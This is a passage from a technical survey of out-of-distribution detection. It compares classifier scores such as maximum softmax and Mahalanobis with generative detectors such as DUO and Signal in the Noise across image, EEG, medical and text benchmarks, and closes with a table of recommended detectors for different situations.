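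A linear detector on CIFAR-100 features had an average AUROC of 0.945 with the first kind of fit and 0.747 with the second. A score computed from an image's distances to the class means, using no OOD data, reached 0.808, so fitting on outliers made the detector worse than this score at finding unfamiliar outliers. On ImageNet the three AUROCs were 0.989, 0.917 and 0.891, so fitting helped, but by much less than the usual test suggests. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate the results on either benchmark.

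### Scores on OpenOOD and newer tests

OpenOOD, a public collection of code and test data, is the standard benchmark for image detectors. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) released the first version in *OpenOOD*, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) extended it to 40 methods and larger datasets in *OpenOOD v1.5*. For CIFAR-10, they train a ResNet-18 classifier three times and average the results. The near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD sets contain images of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, most methods use an existing ResNet-50. They choose the methods' settings using validation images whose classes don't appear in the OOD test sets.

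The table gives AUROCs for a selection of detectors.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| LogitNorm | 0.923 | 0.967 | 0.746 | 0.915 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | – | – |
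| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |

ASH removes most of a network's weaker activations before computing the energy score. LogitNorm changes training so that large logits no longer reduce the loss. Outlier exposure also trains the classifier on images from 597 other classes.

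The last three rows show detectors that estimate density on a classifier's features, and they perform well. On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbour and relative Mahalanobis have the two best near-OOD results among detectors that leave the classifier's training unchanged. On ImageNet, relative Mahalanobis beats the maximum softmax probability by 0.01 on both groups, although ASH does better than either method.

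OpenOOD contains no model of p(x) for raw images, and so no flow, likelihood ratio, typicality test or diffusion detector. Zhang and colleagues explain that the benchmark assumes a classifier already exists and that, to their knowledge, generative methods had not been shown to scale to ImageNet and were generally less competitive. OpenOOD's results can't confirm that judgement, since they don't include those methods. Its ImageNet groups would also suit generative methods poorly, because the split into near-OOD and far-OOD is based on how well existing detectors, all of them classifier-based, performed on each dataset.

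Researchers still use OpenOOD version 1.5 in 2026. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists the same AUROCs for ResNet-50 on ImageNet's far-OOD sets and adds FPR95. OpenOOD counts OOD inputs as positive, so FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Even with these easy outliers, it is 38% for the energy score, 41% for relative Mahalanobis and 51% for the maximum softmax probability.

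Detectors can also use CLIP, which matches images with text, to compare an image with the names of the ID classes and with a list of other labels. With ImageNet as the ID data, the detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) has an AUROC of 0.967 on the far-OOD textures but 0.842 on NINCO, one of the two near-OOD sets.

Most OOD test images come from a different source than the ID images, so a detector may pick up a difference in style instead of an unknown class. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by taking its OOD images from ImageNet's validation set. Annotators examined 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. They kept 655 that clearly show something outside those classes, such as an aquarium fish that ImageNet labels as an electric ray.

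Across eight classifiers and 21 scores, the lowest FPR95 (the share of these OOD images accepted when 95% of ID images are accepted) was 0.644, from relative Mahalanobis on length-normalized DINOv3 features. Scores from the Mahalanobis family were best for six of the eight classifiers. With the best score for each classifier, FPR95 ranged only from 0.644 to 0.802, so choosing a better network or score does not come close to solving the problem. A pixel model would probably do even worse on this test, because the ID and OOD images come from the same source and differ only in what they show.

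### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100

The table below shows results for both kinds of detector on this near-OOD pair. The first two rows come from Javid and colleagues, the next two from OpenOOD v1.5, the CLIP figures from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, and the DINOv3 figure from Barkley and colleagues. Rows with an asterisk are averages over the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

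| Detector | What it learned from | AUROC, CIFAR-10 as ID | AUROC, CIFAR-100 as ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of a diffusion model | ID images | 0.558 | 0.480 |
| DUO | ID images | 0.876 | 0.657 |
| Maximum softmax* | ID images and labels | 0.880 | 0.803 |
| Relative Mahalanobis* | ID images and labels | 0.898 | 0.802 |
| CLIP with text labels | Web images with captions | 0.918 | 0.842 |
| Single Gaussian on DINOv3 features | Web images, then ID images | 0.970 | – |

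With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, DUO nearly matches the maximum softmax probability without using any labels, but it needs 197 function evaluations per image, compared with one for the classifier. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, DUO trails by about 0.15, far more than sampling error could explain.

Differences in protocol could favour either side. Shrinking Tiny ImageNet's images may make them easier to detect, which would raise the OpenOOD averages. OpenOOD also permits tuning on a validation set of outliers, which DUO does not use, but this tuning does not improve the maximum softmax probability.

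### Explaining the gap

Most of the gap on CIFAR-10 comes from the weakness of pixel likelihood. A diffusion model's likelihood for raw images scores 0.558, barely better than guessing. Järve and colleagues' diffusion model of ResNet-18 features reached 0.873 on near-OOD data, close to the softmax score's 0.880. Moving from pixels to features also brings in labels, because the ResNet was trained on them. But DUO reached 0.876 with a diffusion model of pixels and no labels, by scoring images with something other than likelihood.

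Labels seem to matter more with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. A classifier for 100 classes has to learn many distinctions between objects, and some are likely to separate new classes too. Nothing in a pixel model's training marks the shape of an animal as more important than the grass behind it. If this explanation is right, labels should help less when there are only two or three classes, and the EEG results below fit that prediction. Labels are also replaceable, since DINOv3 learned without any and gave the best result in the table.

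Pretraining can explain a large gap between classifier-based and density-based detectors, but not the gap on CIFAR-10, where OpenOOD's classifiers were trained on the same 50,000 images a diffusion model would use. Elsewhere, pretraining clearly helps. When Zhang and colleagues compared a classifier trained on ImageNet with one of the same size that adds a single trained layer to DINOv2, the DINOv2 version detected OOD images better in every test. Density models benefit just as much from such features, so a comparison is unfair if only the classifier uses them.

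Pretraining also makes it less clear what counts as OOD, since the pretraining data may already include the "new" classes. Even then, the network may not recognize them reliably. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) tested 37 models that link images and text and found widespread failures on concepts chosen to be difficult.

Another explanation is that the benchmarks test what classifiers do well. In the first OpenOOD paper, Yang and colleagues say that OOD samples should share no labels with the training data. Lu and colleagues define the task as finding samples outside the training categories, and treat detection from unlabelled normal data as a separate field, anomaly detection. Under these definitions, detecting faulty images from a broken camera does not improve a density model's score.

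OpenOOD v1.5 includes a "full-spectrum" setting that counts corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes as ID, so a detector that flags a badly blurred photo of a dog is penalized for a false alarm. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's formal definition, which calls a distribution OOD if nearly all of it lies where the ID distribution has almost no probability. Heavily blurred photographs would meet that definition if the training data contained none.

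The choice of benchmark clearly affects the ranking, but classifier scores also do worse under covariate shift. On ImageNet's near-OOD sets, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability falls from 0.760 to 0.608. The classifier's accuracy on ID images also falls, from 76% to 54%, so its lower confidence is justified.

The last explanation is that researchers have worked more on classifier scores. Yang and colleagues note that classification-based methods make up most of the field. Yet results on near-OOD data, the harder case, have improved only slightly. On ImageNet's near-OOD sets, the AUROC rose from 0.760 with the 2016 softmax baseline to 0.782 with ASH in 2023, while on far-OOD sets it rose from 0.852 to 0.957. Changing how the classifier is trained helped more on the near-OOD sets, where ASH reached 0.822 with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each training image. Unequal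 effort may therefore explain part of the classifiers' lead on far-OOD data but very little of it on near-OOD data.

### Why uncertainty about the label is the wrong measurement

A classifier can score well on OpenOOD without measuring whether an input is OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that a classifier can't measure this, because it learns only what separates the ID classes from one another. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. When the OOD images showed dogs, the Mahalanobis score on its features had an AUROC of 0.537. Training hadn't rewarded the network for representing the difference between dogs and cats, so their features overlapped almost completely.

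Logit-based scores can also fail when a classifier's confidence doesn't match how familiar the input is. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a good classifier should have low confidence in any single class. When these photographs were the ID data, the AUROC against images of new classes was only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident on pictures of stripes, which belong to no ImageNet class, as on ordinary photographs, and the scores did no better than chance.

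The usual remedies leave the mismatch in place:

- An ensemble of classifiers can measure uncertainty about the network's weights. But that uncertainty shrinks as the ID data grow, so more training data can make detection worse.
- An extra class for "anything else" works only for outliers like the ones in training. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines as ID classes, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", recognized bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice.
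- Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes, but it reduced the classifier's accuracy on images with covariate shift by more than 10%.

The paper goes too far in calling part of the error irreducible. It trains a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features and treats that classifier's error as the minimum for any feature-based detector, but a nonlinear detector could have a lower error. The estimate also depends on the network used. With the largest DINOv2, it was only a little over 5% on a hard set of new classes.

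The argument doesn't favour density models of pixels either, and the paper criticizes them too. There is no particular reason to expect a pixel model of airplanes, cats and trucks to give dogs a low likelihood, because dogs look so much like cats. Detecting the dogs requires features that distinguish them from cats, which can come from labels for more animals or from a network pretrained on a wider range of images. The classifiers in OpenOOD do far better than chance because learning many classes often produces such features, though it isn't guaranteed to.

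### EEG recordings, where the order reverses

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A different amplifier, a wrong filter setting or two swapped cables can change the signal without changing the patient's diagnosis. These are covariate shifts, and they can make a diagnostic classifier fail.

In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tested detectors on shifts of this kind using two hospital datasets. TUAB has recordings, labelled normal or abnormal, from more than 2,300 people, and CAUEEG has recordings from 1,122 people with normal cognition, mild impairment or dementia. For each dataset, they trained a classifier with labels and a flow-matching model without them, both on two-second segments from 19 electrodes. They used no pretrained networks and did not tune the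 detectors on OOD data.

To create OOD data, they altered the test recordings in five ways, at three settings each: changing the sampling rate, shuffling the electrodes, changing the reference electrode, filtering out low frequencies, and filtering out high frequencies. Every altered segment has an unaltered counterpart, so the two groups differ only in the alteration. The table shows each detector's average AUROC over the 15 conditions and its lowest result on either dataset.

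| Detector | Model behind it | TUAB | CAUEEG | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | Classifier | 0.523 | 0.463 | 0.281 |
| Energy | Classifier | 0.514 | 0.518 | 0.230 |
| ODIN | Classifier | 0.522 | 0.473 | 0.305 |
| ASH | Classifier | 0.547 | 0.551 | 0.366 |
| Mahalanobis | Density of classifier features | 0.588 | 0.584 | 0.153 |
| Likelihood | Flow matching | 0.522 | 0.507 | 0.007 |
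| Typicality | Flow matching | 0.693 | 0.742 | 0.504 |
| Density of states | Flow matching | 0.709 | 0.836 | 0.503 |
| Signal in the Noise | Flow matching | 0.903 | 0.911 | 0.604 |

ODIN, another variant of the softmax score, adjusts the input slightly and flattens the probabilities. On average, all four classifier scores and the plain likelihood are close to guessing. The likelihood's average combines very good and very bad results. It detects a changed reference electrode with AUROCs of at least 0.927, but it almost always rates smoothed signals as more likely than in-distribution ones. When a filter removed everything above 15 Hz, its AUROC was 0.016 on TUAB and 0.007 on CAUEEG. Flat segments got the highest likelihoods, just as blank images do. The generative model is therefore useful here only with a score that avoids or corrects this failure.

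Bomatter and Gouk also measured how detection affects diagnostic accuracy. On ordinary TUAB segments, the classifier was right 80.5% of the time. When half the segments had the wrong sampling rate, its accuracy fell to 67.5%, so it was right on only about 54.5% of the altered ones. Signal in the Noise rejected nearly all the altered segments and 1.5% of the ordinary ones, which brought accuracy back to 80.7%. The maximum softmax probability, with a threshold set on ID data, accepted 88% of the ordinary segments and about 90% of the altered ones, so accuracy rose only to 69.3%.

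On unaltered data, the softmax score was more useful than Signal in the Noise. Using it to reject the least certain 12% of segments raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8%, while Signal in the Noise made almost no difference. Together, the two methods reached 84.1% accuracy on the mixed data. They kept only 43.7% of the segments, but half of the data in that test was faulty.

The result has some limits. Bomatter and Gouk also developed Signal in the Noise, so a replication by another group would be valuable. The alterations are artificial and include no new diseases, which a classifier might detect better. The classifiers had only two or three classes to learn, and the test included no pretrained EEG encoder whose features a simple density model could use. The classifier also took less compute to train, running for up to 50,000 steps compared with up to a million for the flow-matching model at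 the same batch size.

In a smaller experiment with a natural shift, both models were trained on one person's recordings and tested on recordings from that person and eight others. Only Signal in the Noise clearly separated the first person from everyone else. But the classifier was more accurate on two of the other eight than on the person it was trained on, so a detector can correctly flag data as unfamiliar and still reject good predictions.

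### Medical images without labels

Classifier-based detectors take their score from a classifier trained on the ID classes, so they can't be used without labels. MVTec-AD, one of the benchmarks in the first version of OpenOOD, consists of photographs of manufactured items, and its training set contains only items without defects. Yang and colleagues could therefore run only anomaly-detection methods on it. The same restriction applies to a hospital archive of normal scans without further labels.

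The choice is then between modelling the images and modelling features from an encoder trained on other data. If a suitable encoder exists, Ding and colleagues' tissue test suggests that the encoder matters far more than the kind of density model. For scans without a suitable encoder, the EEG results suggest training a generative model and testing its latent noise, at least to catch equipment faults. This extrapolates from signals to images, and the pathology data in *OpenMIBOOD*, 503 microscope slides from ten distinct domains, would be a good way to test it.

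### Text

A language model is already an autoregressive density model, so it can compute a document's likelihood in one pass. In 2021, Arora, Huang and He compared this likelihood with classifier confidence on 14 pairs of English datasets. Likelihood did better when the style or source of the text changed, and classifier confidence did better when the meaning changed in ways that affected the label. Results on images and EEG follow the same pattern.

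Classifier confidence can also fail to detect OOD text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tests a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. On two other datasets of sentence pairs, its uncertainty scores had FPR95 values above 0.95 and 0.92, about what a random score would give. One of these datasets, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training data, so the network's confidence may have been justified. SNLI wouldn't count as OOD under a definition that requires new classes.

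The likelihood from a large language model can't be used directly as a detector either, because it describes text in general rather than the operator's own documents. An operator who has fine-tuned the model on those documents can divide the fine-tuned model's likelihood by the original model's. Ren and colleagues used the same background correction on DNA, and here the original model already provides the background. Another option is to fit a density to a language model's features, as Barkley and colleagues showed with a single Gaussian on film reviews.

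### Matching the detector to the situation

The table gives a first choice for common situations, together with the weakness to test for before relying on it.

| Situation | First choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier with many classes is already running, and the aim is to catch new classes | Relative Mahalanobis or nearest neighbour on its features, with the maximum softmax probability as a baseline | New classes that share features with known ones |
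| No labels, but a pretrained encoder suits the data | A single Gaussian or nearest neighbour on the encoder's features | Changes that the encoder ignores |
| Images with no labels and no suitable encoder | A diffusion detector such as DUO | Near-OOD inputs when the ID data are varied, and slow scoring |
| Sensor signals that may suffer equipment or processing faults | A flow-matching model with Signal in the Noise | Mild filtering, and a long training run |
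| Familiar but ambiguous inputs that the classifier may get wrong | The maximum softmax probability | Confident errors on OOD inputs |
| Both equipment faults and ambiguous inputs | Signal in the Noise and the maximum softmax probability together | More inputs left for a person to judge |
| Tables of numbers | The likelihood of a simple flow | Many closely related columns |
| Text from a changed source or in a changed style | The likelihood of a fine-tuned language model, divided by the original model's | New topics in a familiar style |
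| Outliers of a kind known in advance | Outlier exposure | Outliers of any other kind |
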